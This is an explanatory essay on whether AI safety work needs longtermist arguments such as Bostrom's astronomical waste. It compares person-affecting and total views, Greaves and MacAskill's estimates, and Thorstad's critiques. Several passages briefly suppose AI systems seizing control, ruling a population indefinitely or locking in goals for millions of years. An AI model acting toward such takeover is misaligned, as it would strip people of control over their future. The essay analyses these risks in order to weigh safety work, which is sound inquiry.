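# Does AI safety work need the argument from astronomical waste and large future populations?

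## What the question asks

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People who defend it tend to give one of two reasons. Some argue that if humanity survives and settles space, an enormous number of people could live good lives, and that a catastrophe this century would prevent all of those lives. The best-known source for this argument is a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "astronomical waste", his term for the good lives lost while the resources of space go unused. Others say that protecting people alive today is reason enough. Philosophers, researchers and funders disagree about whether AI safety work needs the argument about future lives.

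Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ruth, do the same job on the same team, testing new language models before release. Ana does it for the sake of trillions of possible descendants, while Ruth does it because she wants her two children to grow old. It is hard to see why their different reasons would affect their work on an ordinary day. But they might matter if the team had time to study only one of two dangers, a likelier one that would kill many people but leave humanity to recover, or a less likely one that would kill everyone. They might also matter if a parliamentary committee asked both engineers whether the country should stop building more capable systems for fifty years.

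Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, asked nearly the same question, whether thinking about the very long run ever leads to different conclusions from thoughtful short-term thinking. He answered that it does, but fairly rarely, and in ways that seldom affect practice. He was considering the projects that two future-minded funds were then paying for. Their typical biosecurity grant aimed to prevent pandemics in the next ten to thirty years, and a pandemic on that timescale might kill the donor and everyone she knows. His answer is plausible for grants of that kind, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a fifty-year halt.

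### What counts as safety work, and as a catastrophe

Checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical compound is AI safety work. On a broad reading, so is trying to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad reading in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They also give evidence that people in the field often talk and act as if the term covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. Olle Häggström (2024) uses the term in roughly that narrow way in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He treats existential risk as the focus of AI safety and leaves present-day harms to a neighbouring field, AI ethics.

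The question depends on how AI safety is defined. If it includes work such as preventing programs from leaking medical records, then part of the field clearly doesn't need the argument, since the harm from such leaks doesn't depend on the size of future populations. The dispute is then about work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes.

Those worst outcomes are called existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Such an event need not kill everyone. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, and kept most people miserable for as long as there were people, would qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows why the definition can't rest on extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become uninhabitable, so the definition has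 to specify *premature* extinction. The end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings take over. And a definition based on extinction leaves out cases that look similarly bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence farming.

Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark, counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as that or worse. She grants that this benchmark picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which some people deny. But she thinks even they are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. So two people can agree that existential catastrophes are worth preventing while having different events in mind, and much of the disagreement about AI safety depends on which events those are.

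In practice, someone living a year after such a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. Decisions about existential risk therefore have to rest on probabilities, usually by way of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A smoke alarm that will almost certainly never go off can still have positive expected value, because the fire it guards against would do so much damage. A decision should be judged by the information available when it was made, so a safety project was not a mistake just because the danger it guarded against never came.

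### Whose interests count

Ruth's reasons concern near-term interests, meaning the interests of people alive now and of those who will be born in the next few decades whatever we choose. Her children's chance of reaching old age is one example. Ana's reasons come from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might judge a research grant by its effects on people living a million years from now. Calls to think long-term about poverty or the climate usually concern the next few decades, or a century at most. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts these calls with longtermism, which holds that the right choice today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away.

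Strong longtermism is the further claim that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of our most important choices. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the "far future" as starting a surprisingly long time after a decision, and suggest a hundred years. By that definition, Ruth's grandchildren will live most of their lives in the near future. A strong longtermist would say, for example, that all the near-best ways to spend a government's budget do much more good after the next hundred years than during them.

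The word "long-term" causes trouble here, because it can describe either when a danger arrives or when most of the loss falls. Häggström wants people to stop calling AI safety a long-term issue, on the ground that many leading experts think the decisive breakthrough may come this decade. A longtermist can agree with every word of that. She thinks the danger is close and that most of what it threatens is far away. (The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, treats AI existential safety as a cause that does not depend on longtermism.)

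This rests on an older disagreement about whether it is good to add people to the world. According to the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so a world with an extra million happy people is better than the same world without them. According to a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so a couple who decide against having a child harm nobody, even if the child would have been very happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the person-affecting view by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

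Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, contrasts the two with a donor's choice. She can give to a malaria charity and save a child who will probably live to old age. Or she can give the same sum to a group that works against nuclear war, and very slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the century and goes on to fill a very long future with good lives. In Thornley's example, giving to the nuclear group adds more to the expected number of good lives. The natural objection is that the child already exists, while nearly all of those future people need never exist. Thornley thinks this objection is weaker than it looks, and his paper argues against person-affecting views. The total view has its own problem, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. It implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better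 than a smaller population of people who live very well.

### Why most person-affecting views give the far future little weight

A view built around harm to persons implies little about people in the year 3000, because who comes to exist depends on the timing of conception. Each child grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, or even a second later, they would very probably have had a different child.

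*The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies this to climate policy. Any serious action on the climate will change when a great many people conceive children, and will keep doing so for a very long time. Eventually, nobody alive under the careful policy would have existed under the reckless one. A law that sped up or slowed down AI would presumably have the same effect.

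The people alive in the distant future under the reckless policy would never have existed under the careful one, so the careful policy would not have given them better lives. As long as their lives are worth having, the reckless policy was not bad for them. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, as the person-affecting principle holds, then nothing about that far future counts against the reckless choice. In Parfit's own example, a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves a much poorer world to people who would not otherwise have existed. Most philosophers find it very hard to believe that there is no objection to this, and many of them reject the person-affecting principle because of it.

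Extinction is a simpler case, because if humanity ends, there is no later generation to be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill write that, in the spirit of a person-affecting approach, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". The words "in itself" matter because the people who die in the extinction lose the rest of their lives, and a person-affecting view can count that loss in full.

The word "most" matters because person-affecting views vary. Thornley classifies them partly by whom they treat as extra, meaning people whose welfare doesn't count in the ordinary way. For presentists, that means everyone not yet alive, and for necessitarians, everyone whose existence depends on the choice at hand. "Wide" versions pair the people in one possible future with different people in another and compare them as if they were the same, so they imply that it is bad to leave a worse world to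 whoever comes next. Many philosophers hold an asymmetric version, on which extra miserable lives count against an outcome but extra happy lives don't count in its favour. Someone with a wide or asymmetric view could care a lot about a dreadful far future but hardly at all about one with no people in it.

This affects near-term interests too. The existence of a girl who will be conceived in fifteen years depends on countless choices people have yet to make, so a strict necessitarian would have to call her extra. The phrase "whatever we choose" covers her in a looser sense. Unless disaster strikes, some children will be born in the next few decades, and their interests count as near-term whoever they turn out to be.

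### Needed to justify the work, or to move people to do it

The claim that AI safety "needs" the far future can mean two things. If we set the far future aside, the remaining reasons might be too weak to justify the work, or too few people might do the work, fund it or vote for it. One can easily be true without the other. Ana might be right that trillions of possible lives justify her job and still not feel motivated by the thought, and a bad argument can persuade many people to join the field.

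People often confuse whether longtermism is needed to justify the work with whether it helps to promote or sustain it. Alexander was writing about branding: the word "long-termism" was becoming more prominent in the public image of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good. A reader's comment under his essay, on the forum page *long termism vs existential risk*, agreed that talk of existential risk is more vivid and urgent for outsiders, but added that people who already take the risk seriously can slide into burnout and fatalism, and that hopeful pictures of the long-run future help them to keep going. That is one person's impression, and it concerns stamina. If it were true, longtermism might be necessary to keep a research team together even if the team's work could be justified on other grounds. Slow Boring's newsletter essay *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*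 addresses justification, saying that trying to curb existential risk seems important even without "big philosophy ideas".

What justifies the work depends on probabilities, costs and moral principles, but finding out what motivates people requires asking them or watching what they do.

### Four conclusions an argument might support

"Justify" still needs an object. At least four claims go under the heading of taking AI safety seriously:

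1. Some AI safety work is worth doing.
2. Society should do much more of it than it does now.
3. It is the best use of a donor's money or of a career.
4. Governments and companies should delay advanced AI for a long time.

An argument can be good enough for one of these and fail for the next, so each argument has to be tested against all four. The first requires only that some project does more good than it costs, and Slow Boring's remark may be enough to show that. The second depends on how much society already does and what more money would add. Someone can think the present effort is worthwhile and already about the right size.

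The third is a comparison with every other good cause, so the size of the benefit matters as well as its existence. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen points out that someone may be confident that humanity's survival is good and still not know how much weight to put on reducing extinction risk, because that may depend on exactly how good survival is. Greaves and MacAskill consider several decisions of this kind. A society has a budget to divide, an invented philanthropist named Shivani has money to give, and a young graduate named Adam has to choose between development economics and AI safety research. They think much the same reasoning applies to all three. They stress that their claim is only comparative, since they think we can do a lot of good in the near future but many times more for the far future. They also distinguish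 which option is best from what a person ought to do, so even if AI safety research is the best use of Adam's career, that doesn't by itself mean he would do wrong by becoming an economist.

Delay is a different kind of proposal because it asks people to go without something. Häggström reports a growing feeling in large parts of the AI safety community that technical work on AI's goals is no longer enough, and that "we may also need to pull the brakes" on AI's capabilities. That could mean a delay of a few months to finish a set of tests, or one of decades, and an argument for the shorter delay may not support the longer one. Moral views also disagree sharply about how much people alive today should give up. Thornley notes that someone who maximises expected well-being on the total view would have to accept enormous sacrifices by the present generation for a very small improvement in the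 odds of a long and good future. On what he calls "hard" person-affecting views, those sacrifices would be wrong even if they were certain to work.

Someone can also accept a stronger claim among the four while rejecting a weaker one. For example, they might think AI safety research is a poor use of money because the problem is too difficult to solve in the time available, and favour a long delay for that reason.

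## The argument from astronomical waste

The argument Ana relies on goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the first half of which reads like a case for hurrying. Bostrom estimates how many people could live on the energy of nearby stars, and from that how many people never get to live for each second humanity takes to reach those stars. He then turns to safety, with a second calculation that matters more for AI than the first.

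### From stars to lives

Stars are burning now, and nearly all their energy disperses into empty space. A civilisation with much better technology could use that energy to support people, but it could never recover what had already dispersed. Bostrom wanted a lower bound on the number of lives the lost energy could have supported. These lives never begin, so nobody dies in this part of the argument. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own. Much more of the universe might be within reach, but the larger the region, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will have settled part of it first.

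His calculation has three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second for the whole supercluster, and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ human minds running at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

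All of those people would be simulations. The figure therefore holds only if a computer running the right program would have experiences like ours, and the estimate of computing power depends on a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has built. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gives a second figure that counts only biological humans. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of over 10¹³ lives. Leaving out the simulated minds cuts the figure by a factor of about a quadrillion, but the loss per second is still more than a thousand times the world's present population. Bostrom says it matters only that the numbers are huge, not exactly what they are.

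### From speed to safety

Someone who holds the total view might conclude from this that we should develop technology as fast as we can. If a donor could bring the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second, she would add 10²⁹ lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good.

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong conclusion, because humanity might never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. On his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

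He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same amount of value every year for a billion years. A one-year delay loses one of those years. Adding one percentage point to the chance of settling it gains 1% of the billion years in expectation, or 10 million years, so the two break even at a delay of 10 million years. The break-even delay is longer if galaxies stay usable for more than a billion years. If they stay usable for ten billion, it is 100 million years. It is also longer if success is far from certain, since a delay loses value only if the supercluster gets settled. With a 50% chance of success at the start, it is nearly 20 million years.

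The population figures cancel out when we compare safety with speed. Whether a settled supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, the number multiplies the value of both. Choosing safety over speed therefore requires only that the future be very long and about equally valuable throughout. The size of the population matters when we compare safety with something like malaria nets, whose benefits don't grow with the number of people in space.

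Ana can use the same arithmetic to answer the parliamentary committee that asked about a fifty-year halt. Fifty years is a twenty-millionth of a billion years, so the halt would be worth the delay if it lowered existential risk by more than about five millionths of a percentage point. She would still have to believe that it lowered the risk overall, because a halt that handed the lead to a less careful country might raise it.

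Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. (He reaches a more mixed conclusion for utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who have to weigh safety against speed.)

### Waste and stakes

Bostrom defined "astronomical waste" as the value lost by delaying space settlement. Later writers often use the phrase for the value lost if we never settle space or settle it badly. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, Carl Shulman used it for what we would lose if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal used it for the loss from extinction in general. The entry recommends "astronomical stakes" for this later meaning.

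Even a small risk of existential catastrophe loses far more expected value than the waste does. The universe is about ten billion years old, so the processes that use up its resources probably destroy no more than about one ten-billionth of their value each year. Over a decade, the waste is about a billionth of everything we could attain. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means losing a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times as much.

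They also support opposite approaches to AI. Taken alone, astronomical waste is a reason to build advanced AI sooner, and an engineer could cite the figure of 10²⁹ lives per second to justify skipping safety tests. People who cite Bostrom's paper to defend AI safety work are nearly always relying on the stakes.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three ways to lose most of the value of the future without early extinction. Humanity might survive but never develop mature technology, develop it but use it badly, or start well but ruin things later. In one of his examples of bad use, machines without conscious experience replace us, and their civilisation might be extremely rich but have nobody to enjoy it.

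His first category also limits the case for delay, because it includes a stable world government that permanently blocks new technology. On his account, a halt that could never end would itself be an existential catastrophe, but a delay of several million years still counts as "brief".

### Counting only the Earth

The 2013 paper also shows that the argument depends little on settling space. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, that gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

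Bostrom also gives much larger numbers. He estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵² lives if most future minds run on computers. Even if the second bound has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually multiply to about 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error makes no difference to his conclusion, which gives some indication of how far these figures are from the ones people usually compare.

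He takes the basic intuition from Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the survivors of the first might rebuild and have a billion years ahead of them.

Here Ana and Ruth would disagree about which of two dangers their team should study. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of killing four billion people, and the second a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion. If we count only people alive now, the expected loss is 400 million lives from the first and 800,000 from the second. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives included, the expected loss from the second rises to a trillion. If the team could reduce either danger by the same proportion, Ruth would want to study the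 first and Ana the second.

Bostrom sums up his advice in a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and acknowledges that there are other moral aims.

### What a hundred dollars might buy

Bostrom does not estimate in either paper how much safety a given sum of money can buy. Greaves and MacAskill try to, and they compare their estimate with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The figures below come from the 2021 version of their paper; Greaves and colleagues have since included a version of it in *Essays on Longtermism*.

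They start with three estimates of the expected number of future people, counting digital minds as people if they matter morally as much as we do:

- The most restrictive is 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement and no digital minds. (It is lower than Bostrom's 10¹⁶ mainly because he lets humanity last a thousand times longer.)
- The low estimate is 10¹⁸. A one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the solar system would be enough to produce it.
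- Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think that any reasonable estimate must be at least this high. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would contribute 10³² by itself.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They call this highly conservative, since experts tended to say between 1% and 10%. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. That would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Multiplying this chance by the number of future people gives the first row of this table. They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

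| Lives saved in expectation per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets. Someone who sets aside both space and digital minds can still reach strong longtermism on these numbers, but only by trusting the AI estimate, which has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their figure of 1% per billion dollars is their own judgement.

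The estimate leaves a lot of room for error. AI safety is 4,000 times better than bednets in that column, so the two would be level if $1 billion prevented one catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in a hundred. But the estimate applies to the field as it was when they wrote. They name a single major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spending under $30 million a year, and say that this neglect is crucial to their argument. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

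### What the argument has to assume

The argument depends on counting added happy lives as good, as the total view does. Otherwise the 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people in the table don't count. Bostrom's argument doesn't require full utilitarianism, because someone who thinks that friendship, noble character or beauty make a life good can run the same calculation, as long as she counts those goods in lives that don't yet exist.

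Value also has to keep adding up as the population grows. Bostrom requires that one person's welfare not count for less because many other people are happy too. He allows exceptions, for instance that variety might matter and each extra billion people might add less variety, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps growing. A firm ceiling on value would change the result. If no future, however crowded, could be worth more than ten billion lives, then on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 of AI safety work would do as much good as saving 0.01 lives, which is less than $100 spent on bednets would do.

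Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Utilitarians commonly reject it for moral purposes, and Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and an endless, constant stream of value is worth only about a hundred times its first year. The delay that one percentage point of safety could justify would shrink from 10 million years to about one year.

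The argument also assumes that the future will be good on balance. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that lives today are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably provide the minimum conditions for a decent life. If he is wrong and most future lives would be miserable, helping humanity to survive would do harm on the same astronomical scale. Work to make those lives better would still be enormously valuable. Much AI safety work might be of this kind, since in some of Greaves and MacAskill's AI scenarios a dictator or a machine rules a vast population for as long as civilisation lasts.

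Finally, what we do now has to change the odds, and the change has to last. Most actions have effects that fade or that nobody can predict a century ahead. Greaves and MacAskill answer by pointing to persistent states, which are conditions that tend to continue for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, and rule by an AI that can copy itself indefinitely might be another. If the world could soon enter one of these states, and we can make a better one slightly more likely, the benefit doesn't fade. The increase in probability may be only one in a trillion per $100 spent, and they acknowledge that their argument may depend on taking such small probabilities at face value. The change must also be in the right direction. By the same calculation, a new safety technique would do enormous expected harm if it mainly made companies confident enough to release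 dangerous systems sooner.

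## Whether the astronomical value survives scrutiny

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety is a trillion lives per $100, forty trillion times their figure for bednets. An objection could eliminate nearly all of the AI safety estimate and still leave it above the bednet figure, so it matters how large a reduction each objection justifies.

### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and, for the sake of argument, the total view. He still concludes in *High risk, low reward* that preventing an existential catastrophe may be worth far less than Bostrom and others think, because people who escape one catastrophe can die in the next. Many of those who point to an enormous future also think the risk this century is high, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six. If later centuries are about as dangerous, humanity probably won't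 last long enough to have an enormous future.

Thorstad begins with a simple model taken from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is therefore (1 − r)ⁱ. Summing v(1 − r)ⁱ over all future centuries gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. This is only 4v if the risk is 20% per century, but 999v if it is 0.1%.

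Suppose a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls to 18%, so the chance of getting through the century rises by two percentage points. Getting through is worth 5v (this century, plus the four we can expect afterwards), so the programme is worth 2% of 5v, or 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. If r were 2%, the same proportional cut would add only 0.2 percentage points, but getting through would be worth 50v, so the programme would still be worth 0.1v. In general the gain is f times v, whatever r is, so even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

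At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives, but the comparison with bednets is now much closer. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If total risk stays at 20% per century, that saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100, twice as many as bednets. Someone who thinks the total risk is that high would probably reject their cautious figure of 0.1% for the risk from AI. Ord's estimate is about 10%, and preventing 1% of that would save five lives per $100, two hundred times as many as bednets. AI safety can therefore still beat bednets on this model, but the margin is small enough that a wrong guess about what $1 billion achieves could reverse the result.

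Settling space does little to restore the large numbers if the risk per century is high. If humanity spread in every direction at a constant speed, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Thorstad finds that, with this growth, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times if it is 0.2%. Most of the value lies far in the future, and a civilisation that runs a 20% risk every century is very unlikely to survive that long. Making the cut permanent doesn't help much either. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20%, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five ninths of one century.

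### The time of perils

The usual reply is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the danger lasts only this century and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the world afterwards is worth about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds 2% of that, or 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times the gain in the simple model.

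The table gives the value of that same cut, in centuries, for dangerous periods of different lengths. Thorstad gives the figures for periods of two centuries or more, and the figures for a single century follow from his formula.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
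| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

The value is astronomical only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares humanity's situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should spend a great deal on staying alive if the danger will last a weekend, but if it will last a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

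Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate already assumes a fall in risk of this kind. It assumes that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, and a civilisation can expect to last that long only if its risk averages about 0.01% per century.

### Would safe AI end the danger?

Thorstad considers three other reasons to expect the fall in risk and finds them too weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, and a small Mars colony would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad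 defers the question of whether AI itself could bring the risk down, which is a large gap because many people in AI safety expect safe AI to end the danger.

A more modest argument is that humanity only has to invent superintelligence once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum post written in reply to Thorstad, contrasts this with nuclear war, which can break out in any year as long as the weapons exist. If we survive the invention, the risk from AI may be over. This is plausible, but other dangers would remain. Ord puts engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks at about 3% each over the next century. If the total stayed at 6% per century, humanity could expect to last about sixteen more centuries after surviving the arrival of AI, so lowering AI risk by one percentage point would add about a sixth of a century to its expected future.

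For the future to be astronomically long, safe AI would have to deal with those other dangers too. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this could be feasible. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They stress that they are mostly claiming that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* includes such institutions among several developments that could fix the course of the future within our lifetimes.

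Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, lists what would have to go right. The safe AI would have to be able to prevent engineered pandemics and great-power wars, and to stop anyone who tried to build an unsafe AI. Its goals could never drift, nobody who wanted to misuse it could ever gain control of it, and it would have to handle any unknown danger that arose. Including the steps before and after these, he counts 18 premises. If each independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance of all 18 being true would be 0.56%, and at 50% each it would be 0.0004%. Bernard warns readers not to take these numbers seriously, partly because the premises are correlated. For example, an AI that could prevent any pandemic could probably also stop a rival AI. He still thinks a low probability is reasonable. The Forum post gives a 5% or 10% chance that something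 will secure our long-term survival, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

Safe AI is probably the best reason to expect the risk to fall, since it might address the dangers that worry people most within decades. This justifies giving the time of perils hypothesis some probability, but not assuming it. The mechanism is also worrying, because an institution that could block every dangerous project for a million years could also be a permanent dictatorship, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

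This changes Ana's answer about the fifty-year halt. If safe AI would end the other dangers, a halt leaves humanity exposed to them for fifty more years. On Ord's figures, that means about a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the halt would have to lower AI risk by about three percentage points to break even, compared with a few millionths of a point when she considered only the delay to space settlement.

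### Small chances of a vast payoff

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. On the restrictive estimate, $100 of AI safety work saves 100 lives if humanity lasts a million years. With a 1% chance of such a future, $100 still saves one life in expectation, forty times as many as the same money spent on bednets.

Thorstad answers in a 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, that nobody has justified the 1% probability. He argues that it is easy to invent futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time, and that most of them deserve a minute probability because they can't all be true. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is very high now, that it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and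 that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Yetter-Chappell responded in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration, and that Thorstad's paper had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive. He is right that this doesn't show its probability is negligible. They now disagree about what probability the evidence supports, and neither has a calculation that would settle it.

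Thorstad calls his wider strategy "shedding zeroes". A defender of longtermism can concede that one premise has only a 1% chance of being true and still keep the argument, but each further concession of that size removes two more zeros from the estimated value. Bringing the far-future benefit of AI safety below that of bednets would take seven such independent concessions on the main estimate, but only two on the restrictive estimate. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes brings the value well below the leading estimates, and perhaps low enough to threaten the case for this work.

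Other critics object to basing decisions on tiny probabilities. Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any certain benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one. People who reject it sometimes ignore probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet set the threshold at around one in 100,000 and Émile Borel at one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton prefers one in two quadrillion.

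Greaves and MacAskill think their argument can survive a threshold like this, at least for society as a whole. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They put the chance that $1 billion would prevent an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or more. But a single donor's $100 has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so, far below Borel's threshold. It isn't obvious which of these chances should count. A good reason to use the larger one is that if eight billion people each ignored a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 of them would die.

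Thorstad points out that preventing a catastrophe doesn't guarantee an astronomical future. If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, then even spending the billion dollars has only a one-in-ten-million chance of securing such a future. Someone who ignores chances that small can still value preventing the catastrophe, but mainly for the sake of the nearer future.

### Not knowing which way the effects run

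Ana's new testing method might prevent a catastrophe, or it might reassure a company enough to release a dangerous system early. She has serious arguments on both sides and no way to weigh them, so she can't treat the two possibilities as cancelling out, as she could if she had no evidence either way. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Suppose she can say only that her method changes existential risk by between minus and plus 0.001 percentage points. With 10²⁴ future people, the expected result is anywhere between ten billion billion lives lost and ten billion billion saved.

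Defenders of longtermism reply that our ignorance is seldom so evenly balanced. Hardly anyone thinks that a nuclear war would improve humanity's chances. They can also point out that bednets have unknown distant effects, since a child who survives malaria may have thousands of descendants. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to prefer bednets only if we set aside distant effects for both options and compare what we can foresee. Even then, Ruth still has Ana's problem. A system released too early could kill Ruth's children, so she too needs to know whether the method does more good than harm.

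Christian Tarsney has modelled a milder version of the worry, which he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. He supposes that we can make a difference but that later events may erase it, so the further away a date is, the less likely we are to influence what happens then. He finds that longtermist projects still do well if we simply maximise expected value, but on some views about how the future will go, they do well only because of minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. Anyone who sets such chances aside would then have to judge the projects on their nearer effects.

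### Whether the unborn lose anything

On a person-affecting view, the astronomical value disappears however safe later centuries turn out to be, and arguments about probability can't bring it back.

However, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse has a problem of its own. Suppose a couple could remain childless, have a daughter whose life would be well worth living despite a painful disease, or have the same daughter and treat the disease. On this view, remaining childless is exactly as good as having the daughter untreated, and exactly as good as having her treated. This implies, absurdly, that treating her would make the world no better.

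A common repair is to say that we can't rank a world with the extra person against a world without her. But then it becomes hard to condemn some policies whose only effect on existing people is to harm them. Suppose a policy gives everyone alive a mild headache and also leads to a billion extra happy people. The headaches are bad and the extra people are supposed to count for nothing, so the policy ought to be worse than doing nothing, but we can't say it is if we can't rank the two worlds.

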